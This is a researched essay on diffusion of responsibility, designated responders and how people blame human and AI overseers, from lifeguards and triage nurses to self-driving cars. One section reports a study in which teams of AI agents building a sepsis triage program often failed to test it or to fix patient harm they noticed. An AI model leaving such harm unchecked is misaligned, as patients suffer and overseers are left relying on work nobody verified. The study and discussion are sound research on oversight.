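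Everyone would prefer someone else to help, but would rather help than have nobody do it. If nothing distinguishes the people from each other, the natural solution is for each to help with the same probability, chosen so that helping and holding back are equally attractive. Game theorists call this the *symmetric mixed equilibrium*. If *q* is the probability that a given person holds back, the two options compare as follows:

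- Helping always gives *b* − *c*.
- Holding back gives *b* unless all the others hold back too, so on average it gives *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N*−1)).

These are equal when *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. Each person therefore holds back with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)), and the chance that all *N* do so is:

P(nobody helps) = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

Suppose that a helper gives up a fifth of the benefit by helping, so *c*/*b* is 0.2. The last column shows how often a designated person must act to make help more likely than it would be from the group, if no one else helps once that person is designated.

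| People in the group | Chance that each helps | Chance that nobody helps | Designated person must act more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 96% of the time |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 91% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 87% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 83% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 80% |

In this model, adding people makes the victim less safe, because each person becomes less likely to help and this outweighs what the newcomers contribute. Naming one person is therefore most useful in a large group. When only two people can see the swimmer, help is already so likely that naming one and sending the other home would probably make things worse.

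In the model, a designated person who knows that everyone else will stand back always helps, since helping gives her *b* − *c* and holding back gives her nothing. She needs no sense of duty or fear of blame, as long as everyone knows who is supposed to go. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, each of ten people can expect 8 without designation. With it, the designated person still gets 8 and the other nine get 10. The 83% matters because real people fail for reasons that the model leaves out. They look away, freeze, overestimate how well they can swim or do not realise that the job is theirs.

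Laboratory games support the model only in part. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. In *Yes, I'll Do it*, an experiment with groups of between three and about 100, the rate did not fall steadily as groups grew. In most versions of that game, people also volunteered more often than the model predicts, which makes naming one responder harder to justify. If each of ten people helped 30% of the time instead of 16%, the group would fail to produce a helper only 3% of the time, and a single named responder would have to be more than 97% reliable to do better.

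Naming a responder may help even when one person is obviously best placed to act, such as the only strong swimmer in a group. In *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues studied games in which volunteering cost some players less than others. Players did not reliably settle on having the lowest-cost player volunteer. The strong swimmer may know that she is the best choice but be unsure whether the others know it too.

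### Keeping everyone else alert

In May 2011, Raymond Zack, 53, walked into the sea at Alameda, California, and stood up to his neck in water about 150 yards from shore for almost an hour. His foster mother told the emergency services that he was trying to drown himself. Police and firefighters came but did not go in. According to police reports, the police expected the firefighters to do so. The firefighters had called for a Coast Guard boat, and later said they lacked current training and certification for that kind of rescue. Dozens of people watched from the beach and their homes, apparently expecting the professionals to act. Several minutes after Zack collapsed, a member of the public brought him to shore, and he died in hospital. Much about the case is disputed, but on this account almost everyone was relying on people who did not think they could attempt the rescue.

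How much other people hold back can matter more than how reliable the designated person is. Suppose that one of the ten people in the model is a lifeguard who acts 80% of the time. If the other nine stop paying attention, nobody helps 20% of the time, which is worse than the 17% without a lifeguard. If the nine stay as ready to help as before, all of them hold back only a fifth of the time, so the chance that neither they nor the lifeguard help falls to 4%. A sign announcing a lifeguard should therefore also tell swimmers to shout if they see someone in trouble. An employer who names a safety officer should add that anyone may still stop a dangerous machine.

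Naming a backup who also acts 80% of the time, independently of the lifeguard, again cuts the risk from 20% to 4%. But two people with the same duty may each wait for the other. If the backup assumes the lifeguard has noticed, and so steps in only half the time when the lifeguard fails to act, the risk is 10%. A definite rule would help, such as having the backup go in if the lifeguard is still in her chair five seconds after a shout. The backup should also sit away from the lifeguard, because glare that hides a swimmer from one chair will also hide him from the next.

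Confirming acceptance matters because the designated person may not know about the job. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Priya never read the notice that made her safety officer. Even if she always acted once she knew, she would act at most 80% of the time, below the 83% she needs in a group of ten. Asking her to reply would remove that risk. It would also let her say that she cannot do the job, which the police in Alameda needed to hear from the firefighters at the start.

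The same misunderstanding can happen at any shift change. A lifeguard who leaves at noon may assume her replacement is already watching, while he assumes she will stay until he has put his bag down. A simple rule is that she keeps the duty until he says he has it. At worst, both then watch for a minute or two. Without the rule, there may be a minute when neither is watching but the swimmers believe someone is.

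First-aid courses often teach rescuers at a cardiac arrest to point to one person, tell that person to call an ambulance and ask them to come back and confirm it. Markey's results fit the advice to single someone out, although a request in a chat room is very different from a collapse in the street. Asking for confirmation addresses a separate problem, that the person may have nodded without understanding.

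### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by writing files, running code and sending messages. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, for five of Anthropic's Claude models. It defines diffusion of responsibility as agents failing in a team to prevent a harm they would prevent on their own. This definition is based on behaviour, so it applies whether or not an agent can feel obliged.

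In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders.

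Srinivasan and colleagues scored each program by the share of sepsis cases it caught. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' logs. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it fail patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, some agent saw the harm in only 27% of ordinary team runs. Nine agents together were less likely than one to check, which is a worse failure than in the seizure experiment. There, five listeners together would have been about as likely as one to include someone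 who helped by the time the victim's voice cut out.

The lack of checking accounts for only part of the difference. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference falls to 18 points after adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, to 17 after also adjusting for whether anyone saw the harm, and to 4 after also adjusting for whether anyone tried to fix it. More of the difference is therefore associated with failing to attempt a fix than with failing to test. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this does not establish causes, because they did not control which runs included a test or a fix.

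They then tried several ways of organising the teams. In one, the manager made one coder the *safety lead*, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it. In another, all nine agents could raise problems in a group chat. In a third, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many more points each arrangement scored than an ordinary team, averaged across models. The second task was to build a news recommender, which the researchers scored by how much misinformation it kept out of its top 50 articles.

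| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead improved results about twice as much as group discussion, whose effect was not statistically significant. On the recommender task, naming a lead alone made no significant difference and did worse than group discussion. At least one agent noticed the misinformation in the recommender's output in only about 7% of ordinary team runs, and authority to fix a problem may do little good if nobody recognises it. The effect of naming a lead on the sepsis task also varied by model, with a gain of 79 points for Mythos Preview and none for Opus 4.1.

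The most direct test of designation was a version of the sepsis task in which every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and was told to fix any problem, no matter whose part it came from. This gave eight agents much the same duty that the safety lead had alone, but it did not eliminate the gap between the group and a single agent. Having agents review each other's work or telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not eliminate it either.

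A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, so a higher score can reflect more caution instead of better checking. Srinivasan and colleagues think the safety document raised scores by making agents more cautious, since it hardly changed how often they tested the program or saw the harm. The safety lead's gain shrank by 76% after adjusting for testing, seeing the harm and trying to fix it, which suggests that the lead did more than make the team cautious. All five models came from one company, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

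In an ordinary team in this study, the manager had named one agent for each of the eight parts. Agents tended to keep to their own part even when they saw harm that they would have tried to prevent if working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that changes whatever it likes can also cause harm. But nobody had the job of checking whether the eight parts worked together. Similarly, a beach could have a lifeguard for every stretch of sand but nobody assigned to check that the emergency phone works.

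## Whether people assigned to oversee AI are blamed as protectors

A hospital that uses an AI system to sort emergency patients may assign a nurse to check its decisions. Suppose the system puts a dying man at the back of the queue, the nurse leaves him there, and he dies. On one view, people will blame her much as they would blame a lifeguard who stays in her chair while a swimmer drowns, because the hospital gave her the job to prevent such mistakes from causing harm.

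On the rival view, the nurse's duty weighs less than a lifeguard's because she shares responsibility for the outcome with the company that built the triage system and the hospital that chose to use it, whereas nobody made the sea. The system is also usually right, so she seldom has to act. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes an operator's role responsibility from her causal responsibility, which is her actual influence on the outcome. Someone who formally makes the final decision can have very little influence on the outcome.

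The rival view implies that people will blame the nurse much more for acting wrongly than for failing to act. If she overrides a correct decision and the patient dies, the mistake is hers alone. If she fails to override a wrong decision, the system made the first mistake, so sharing blame with it should reduce hers only in this case. A duty as strong as a lifeguard's should make the difference in blame smaller.

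### Who has the duty

The EU's AI Act divides the duty between two organisations. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain, Article 14 requires the provider, which develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary skills. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, lists what Article 14 expects an overseer to be able to do:

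- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it
- stop the system

Staying alert is hard. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Both articles put the duty on a company or public body. The nurse's own duty comes from her employer's decision to assign her. If the hospital names nobody, it breaks Article 26, but no particular nurse has failed. If it names a trained nurse with authority to reorder the queue and she ignores the screen, the hospital may have complied with the article, and she has failed. If it names her but gives her no such authority, the hospital has failed, although the public may still blame her because her name is on the rota.

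These rules do not apply yet. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, an amending law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Until then, an overseer's duty must come from another source, such as her contract or the rules of her profession.

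In the United States, six AI companies have made commitments that come even less close to making a particular person responsible. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would set up its own safety team and hire an outside auditor to check its models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. A company can keep the first promise by setting up a team of ten in which nobody in particular has to stop a dangerous model, even if all ten see a warning and wait for each other to act.

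Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, hold that oversight requires an organisation to designate individuals and train them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and fitting intentions. The first three conditions are enough to make her morally responsible. A nurse who sees the AI's mistake and could correct it, but leaves it alone out of spite, is therefore fully responsible even though she is not an effective overseer. The same is true of a malicious lifeguard.

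People who oversee AI agents may have a different kind of duty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she checked every reply, she would gain nothing by having the agent. The paper proposes that she do most of her overseeing beforehand, by setting rules and specifying when the agent must consult her, and then inspect the results and revise the rules. If the agent then reveals a confidential result, her omission may have been leaving out a rule a week earlier rather than missing that email. Baum and colleagues think she would have to answer for the outcome even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. It is unclear whether onlookers would agree, since the experiments so far mostly concern a single decision that someone could have corrected.

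### The driver whose job is to watch

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020), with several colleagues, came closest to comparing a human overseer's omission with a matching act. In their stories, a car has a main driver and a monitor, whose job is to watch the main driver and step in if it makes an error. Either can be a person or a machine. In a *bad intervention*, the main driver is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into a pedestrian. In a *missed intervention*, the main driver is heading for a pedestrian and the monitor fails to swerve away.

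Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Awad and colleagues combined the two ratings and published regression coefficients. Adding up the coefficients for a human monitor gives these estimates:

| Study | Participants | Bad intervention (act) | Missed intervention (omission) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one death or none | 786 | 85.1 | 75.6 | 9.5 |
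| 2: one death or none | 382 | 82.3 | 68.1 | 14.2 |
| 3: five deaths or one | 389 | 37.8 | 41.4 | −3.6 |

In the first two studies, the omission was rated high and the act somewhat higher, which fits the view that harmful acts stay worse even for protectors. In the third study, somebody died whatever the monitor did, and the omission was rated slightly worse. But these figures are sums from a statistical model, not averages of participants' answers about each case, and no test of the differences has been published. The 3.6-point difference in the third study is therefore weak evidence that people judge a protector's omission to be worse than a harmful act.

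Even the gaps in the first two studies may at least partly reflect shared blame, as the rival view predicts, rather than the distinction between acts and omissions. The main driver had also made an error when the monitor missed one, but had done nothing wrong when the monitor swerved wrongly. The stories also include nobody without a duty, such as a passenger in the back seat who either grabs the wheel and causes a crash or sees the danger and keeps quiet, so they cannot show whether being assigned to monitor narrowed the gap.

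A second result favours the view that monitoring is a serious duty. When both drivers erred, participants rated the monitor within two points of the main driver in four of the five studies, and about seven points lower in the other. These estimates combine people and machines, but they give little sign that participants regarded monitoring as a lesser job than driving.

The paper is better known for finding that people blame the human more than the machine when both make mistakes. The difference was about 17 points in the first two studies but under 3 points in the last, which had a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The first two studies date from 2017, when few people had been in such a car, so participants today might expect more of the machine and less of the person watching it.

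### Approving a mistake or letting it pass

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a newer experiment using stories in which an AI triage system misclassifies a patient, who dies. The nurse's role varies between versions. In one, the nurse is *in the loop*, meaning that the system's decisions need human authorisation. In another, the nurse is *on the loop* and intervenes only when necessary. In a third, the nurse is *out of the loop*, meaning that people have effectively given up control once the system is running.

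The first two versions roughly contrast an act with an omission. The nurse in the loop presumably approved the fatal decision, while the nurse on the loop only failed to stop it. Participants still held the two almost equally responsible. They presumably held the nurse out of the loop much less responsible, since the ratings for that nurse differed from each of the other two by more than 1.39 standard deviations.

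This is some of the best evidence that the gap can close for an overseer, but with 260 participants divided among three versions, the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so a modest gap could remain. Approving a machine's mistake is also a milder act than making the mistake oneself. A stricter comparison would use a nurse who moved a correctly classified patient to the back of the queue, and participants might judge that nurse more harshly than either of the others. In the out-of-the-loop version, the nurse has neither the duty nor the power to intervene, so the large difference cannot be attributed to duty alone.

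Research on physicians suggests that people may be harsher when harm comes from overriding an AI system than from following it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults stories in which a physician accepts or rejects an AI system's recommendation and the patient comes to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as suggesting that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting such advice. The physician chooses a treatment either way, so following the advice is not an omission. But an overseer could likewise conclude that letting a doubtful decision stand is safer than changing it and being wrong.

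### Whether others' blame reduces the overseer's

In a second experiment with 520 people, *In the loop, out of sync* varied two features of the triage system: whether it responded to the considerations that the people in charge would think decisive, and whether at least one person understood its abilities and limits. These features significantly affected how responsible participants held the hospital's board and IT staff, but made no detectable difference to the nurse's rating. Participants apparently blamed the board and IT staff more without blaming the nurse less, so sharing the blame did not seem to dilute it.

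People may blame someone more for a team's mistake when their teammate is a machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked participants about a bank employee who processes loans with a teammate. When the team made a seriously harmful mistake and it was unclear whose fault it was, participants in one study rated the employee's responsibility at 65.6 out of 100 if the teammate was an AI system and 51.4 if the teammate was a person. The effect appeared in all four studies, including those where participants imagined being the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to people's belief that an AI system has less autonomy, which leaves the human as the one who could have exercised judgment. They did not preregister the studies, and the employee was a teammate, not an overseer. Still, if working with an AI system makes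 people hold someone more responsible, being assigned to check the system seems unlikely to make them hold that person less responsible.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found the opposite pattern. In one of their studies, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agents were people or machines. Blame depended mainly on who had broken a norm. An overseer who ignores a warning has clearly broken one, but their results suggest that people would blame her somewhat less if the machine had broken one too.

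*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* comes closest to an experiment that varies the assignment itself. Participants judged the supervisor of an AI system or robot to be more responsible, and to deserve more punishment, when the system worked under supervision than when it was completely autonomous. They judged the other people and organisations connected with the system to be less responsible, and to deserve less punishment, when it was supervised. Supervision thus seems to concentrate blame on the supervisor, as one would expect of an assigned duty. Supervision also increased blame for the supervisor when the wrongdoer was a person, so participants did not seem to regard supervising a machine as a different sort of job. However, the study had no matching case in which a supervisor caused the harm by acting.

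Whether blame looks shared also depends on how researchers ask. When shares of fault must add up to 100%, giving more to one party always takes some from another, even if jurors' anger at one does not affect their anger at the other. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 mock jurors divide fault this way for accidents involving generative AI. About 36% of them gave some to the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, so its share had to go to the company that deployed it, its user or the victim. Some of that share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. An overseer, though not a user, could pick up blame in the same way if named in a lawsuit.

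People can also hold someone less responsible without punishing them less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend real money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after getting advice. They saw those who had followed a person's advice as less responsible than those who had followed an AI system's, but punished both equally.

### Told to take over, or merely able to

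Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, told 250 people about a car that had driven itself well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. The researchers estimate that participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver on a 100-point scale, and its manufacturer about 56 points less.

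Participants held a distracted driver about 10 points more responsible than one who had been watching the road. Whether he was looking for a podcast or thinking about dinner made no reliable difference. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but this did not reduce his responsibility or increase anyone else's. Perhaps they thought it was part of his job to stay able to take over. They rated his responsibility, not his blame, and nobody in the stories caused a crash by taking over wrongly.

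Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied cases in which nobody had to watch the machine. According to Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, one of their experiments told 136 Norwegians about the owner of a fully autonomous car that swerves into traffic. The half who learned that the car had a manual mode, and that the owner had left it in autonomous mode, condemned the owner more than the other half did. Stories about a robot surgeon, an AI system that reads X-rays and a stock-picking program gave similar results. Arnestad and colleagues found the effect even when the person had no time to take control, which limits how far such blame can be read as a judgment that the person had a real chance to help.

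In the study by Beckers and colleagues, the car told the driver to take over, and participants blamed him far more than the manufacturer. In the study by Arnestad and colleagues, the owner merely could have driven, and participants held the manufacturer more liable than him, although the manual mode narrowed the difference. These results would be expected if an explicit assignment adds a lot to blame and the mere ability to act adds a little. But the studies also asked different questions. Beckers and colleagues asked about responsibility in general, while Arnestad and colleagues asked who was liable for the damage. The owner had also chosen autonomous mode, which is an act rather than an omission. An experiment that changed only whether the owner was required to watch the road would be much more informative.

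Some direct evidence indicates that perceived duty affects blame. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) asked participants about a poisoning that followed an AI app's mistaken advice about a mushroom. Participants blamed a party more when they thought it had a greater obligation and ability to prevent the poisoning, as Malle and colleagues' model of blame predicts.

### How overseers judge themselves

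An overseer who expects little blame may watch less carefully, so it also matters how responsible overseers feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI assistant greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash.

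Participants with only one available action made better decisions but felt less morally responsible than the rest. They also felt they had caused less and known less. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference, so a choice between two actions seems to be enough to preserve a sense of responsibility. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of their decisions, so the study contains very few deliberate omissions.

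These ratings are participants' judgments of themselves. Observers might be less forgiving of someone who approved the only available action, since people in Arnestad and colleagues' experiments condemned the human more for having an option that was of no practical use. If an organisation gives its overseer only one possible action, the overseer could therefore feel little responsibility and still get most of the blame.

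### Two fatal crashes

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary, so she had a protector's duty to act. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. She failed to watch the road and braked too late. The car also failed to brake in time, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the computer was driving.

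When Awad and colleagues published their paper, a prosecutor had cleared Uber of criminal liability and Vasquez's case was unresolved. Later in 2020, prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The only person convicted was the one with the assigned duty, which is consistent with the first view. But a plea bargain depends on what both sides expect from a trial, and a company is harder to convict of a crime than a person. Vasquez also looked at her phone, so her case is not purely one of failing to act.

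*Benavides v. Tesla* was a civil case, in which jurors could divide the fault. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The car ran through the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee failed to watch the road or brake, but he also pressed the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold a defective system and not adequately warned drivers about its limits.

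In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million. Jurors also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so they evidently judged it more severely than its 33% suggests. The verdict does not show how much of McGee's 67% was for failing to watch and how much was for pressing the accelerator. It also does not show that Tesla's fault made McGee seem less blameworthy, because the percentages had to add up to 100 and any fault assigned to Tesla automatically reduced his share.

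## Whether AI systems assigned to monitor are blamed for inaction

The jury in the Tesla case divided the fault between the driver and the company. It gave none to Autopilot, since a program cannot legally be at fault. Outside a courtroom, people can still blame a machine. Suppose a swimming pool relies on an *AI monitor*, a system assigned to watch people or other systems and to warn or intervene. The monitor identifies a drowning swimmer but never sounds the alarm. People might blame it much as they would blame a lifeguard. Or they might treat it like a smoke detector that failed to go off during a fire, and blame whoever made it, installed it or failed to check it.

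People expect things of machines. For example, it sounds natural to say that a smoke detector is supposed to go off. People may also judge machines by the same norms they apply to humans. Meier and colleagues found that, in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, breaking a norm raised blame about as much for machines as for people.

But expecting a system to act does not mean that it has a duty to act. People don't think a smoke detector that fails to sound has wronged the family asleep upstairs. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) points out that blaming a robot for a deliberate choice presupposes that it can weigh conflicting reasons. The duty may also stay with whoever delegated the job, just as a lifeguard who asked a small child to watch the water would still be on duty herself.

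### A repair robot and a runaway train

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge humans and robots in the same moral dilemma. In its story, a repairman or an advanced repair robot is inspecting a rail switch in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Switching it to a side rail would save the four but kill a miner working there. Participants say whether switching the train is morally permissible, learn what the repairman or robot did, and then rate how much blame that agent deserves. Later studies reused the story with small changes.

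Across two online experiments with 316 people, participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one miner for the others, and blamed it more when it did not. Komatsu and colleagues then ran the switch story in Japan. In a second experiment, in Japan and the United States, the only way to stop the train was to open a chute, which would drop a worker to his death. Each participant read one version. These were the average blame ratings:

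| Story | Who decided | Acting (one dies) | Not acting (four die) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Japan | Human | 38.3 | 22.0 | 16.3 |
| Switch, Japan | Robot | 36.3 | 30.4 | 5.9 |
| Chute, both countries | Human | 41.2 | 14.3 | 26.9 |
| Chute, both countries | Robot | 42.4 | 23.7 | 18.7 |

Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human for acting, but blamed it more than the human for not acting. The robot's inaction still drew less blame than its action, but this gap was narrower than the human's. In the switch story, the robot's gap has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so it could be zero. The pattern was similar in both countries, although the extra blame for the robot's inaction was not significant among the Americans alone.

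These averages leave out participants who didn't consider the robot a proper target of moral judgment. Some wrote that it was just a robot, and others blamed its designers. In the robot versions, they made up 16% of participants in the first experiment, and 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans in the second. Counting them all as giving the robot no blame would have lowered its average for inaction from 30.4 to about 25 in the switch story and from 23.7 to about 19 in the chute story, removing more than half of the extra blame for its inaction.

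In later American studies by Scheutz and Malle, with over 3,000 participants in total, people thought intervention equally permissible for humans and robots but still blamed the robot more for not intervening. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can more easily imagine, and so excuse, a human's reasons for not acting. Most people can understand a repairman who cannot bring himself to kill someone. The robot may get more blame because it lacks that excuse, rather than because people think it has a stricter duty to save lives.

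All these experiments predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, so participants were judging a machine unlike any they had used. People who now talk to AI systems every day might expect more of a monitor or be more inclined to see its inaction as a malfunction.

### Who else people could blame

Whether people blame the machine may depend on who else they can blame. In the train experiments, participants rated blame only for the robot, so those who thought its maker had programmed it badly could not rate the maker separately. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared a robot, a human and a company. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it did not, the opposite of the usual pattern for humans. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research in which people blamed service robots less than the firms using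 them, and an argument by Stuart and Kneer that people look for humans to blame when harm occurs.

Online experiments may also exaggerate how readily people hold machines accountable. In the laboratory study in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), participants were unwilling to blame or punish a robot. Lee and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to punish robots online than offline.

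### When a warning would cost nothing

The repair robot had a good reason not to switch the train, because doing so would have killed a man who was otherwise safe. A pool monitor has no such reason to keep its alarm silent. In the train story, one person dies if the robot acts and four die if it doesn't, so the difference in blame is not omission bias in the strict sense. The robot's job was also to inspect the switch, not to protect the miners.

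If the side rail were empty, people would presumably blame both the repairman and the robot far more for doing nothing. The gap in blame might also shrink. If people blame the robot more because they sympathise with a man who will not kill, they should blame the two about equally when nobody has to be killed.

Giving advice is closer to giving a warning. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) compared human and robot advisers who recommended either action or inaction. Average blame for recommending inaction was 5.26 for the robot and 3.39 for the human. For recommending action, it was 4.16 and 3.30. The robot's higher average for recommending inaction is the reverse of omission bias, but the evidence for a reversal is very weak, since the data were only 1.35 times more likely if the two kinds of advice drew different blame than if they drew the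 same blame. Recommending inaction also differs from the pool monitor's inaction, because the adviser says something and the monitor stays silent.

The car experiments by Awad and colleagues included machines with an assigned duty to intervene, but no machines without that duty for comparison. Swerving also means taking control of a car, which is riskier than sounding an alarm.

### An experiment at the pool

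A better experiment would vary whether the watcher is a person or an AI system, whether it has the job of protecting swimmers, and whether it causes the death by acting or by failing to act. Suppose a swimmer starts to sink during a race in another part of the pool. Either Tom, an attendant at a screen, or an AI system connected to the same cameras recognises that the swimmer will drown without help. An alarm would stop the race. In the omission version, the watcher doesn't sound it. In the action version, a sensor in the water is about to set off the alarm, and the watcher cancels it. In every version, the swimmer drowns because the watcher gives priority to finishing the race.

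The watcher's job is to look out for swimmers in trouble in half of the stories, and only to time the race in the other half. In both, the watcher sees the same swimmer and has the same control over the alarm. Cancelling an alarm is a milder act than holding someone under water, but it matches the omission closely because both leave the swimmer without an alarm that would have saved him.

Participants should rate blame for the AI system, its maker and the pool that operates it on three separate scales, rather than dividing 100% among them. In Tom's versions, the firm that trained him can replace the maker. Participants should also be able to answer that blaming a machine makes no sense. Researchers should report the results with and without those who choose that answer, because excluding them removes many of the people who see the machine as a tool.

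If people hold machines to role duties, assigning an AI system to watch swimmers should narrow the gap between blame for its acts and blame for its omissions about as much as the same assignment does for Tom. If people see the system as a tool, the assignment should mainly increase blame for the maker and the pool, because a safety system that fails to respond to a drowning swimmer is defective, while a system bought only to time swimmers is not.

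If a duty removed a gap of 0.45 standard deviations for Tom but didn't change the gap for the AI system, the experiment would need about 2,480 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each participant would read one of eight versions, with about 310 people per version. If a quarter of those who read about the AI system refused to blame a machine, researchers would need about 410 people for each of the four AI versions to still get 310 ratings per version.

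### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems that scan for misuse detected a ChatGPT account that the company linked to the "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It banned the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a member of staff at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

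Who made the decision in June is disputed. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Complaints filed in September allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the recommendation (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team was involved in the decision or that public relations played any part.

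In both versions of events, the automated system raised the alarm and people decided not to pass it on. Critics are therefore condemning the company's failure to act, not the AI monitor's. The shooter's second account is a closer parallel to the silent pool monitor, since OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting. The plaintiffs blame the company for failing to act on that account too, but they could hardly have sued the detection software, so the lawsuits don't show whether people blame it.

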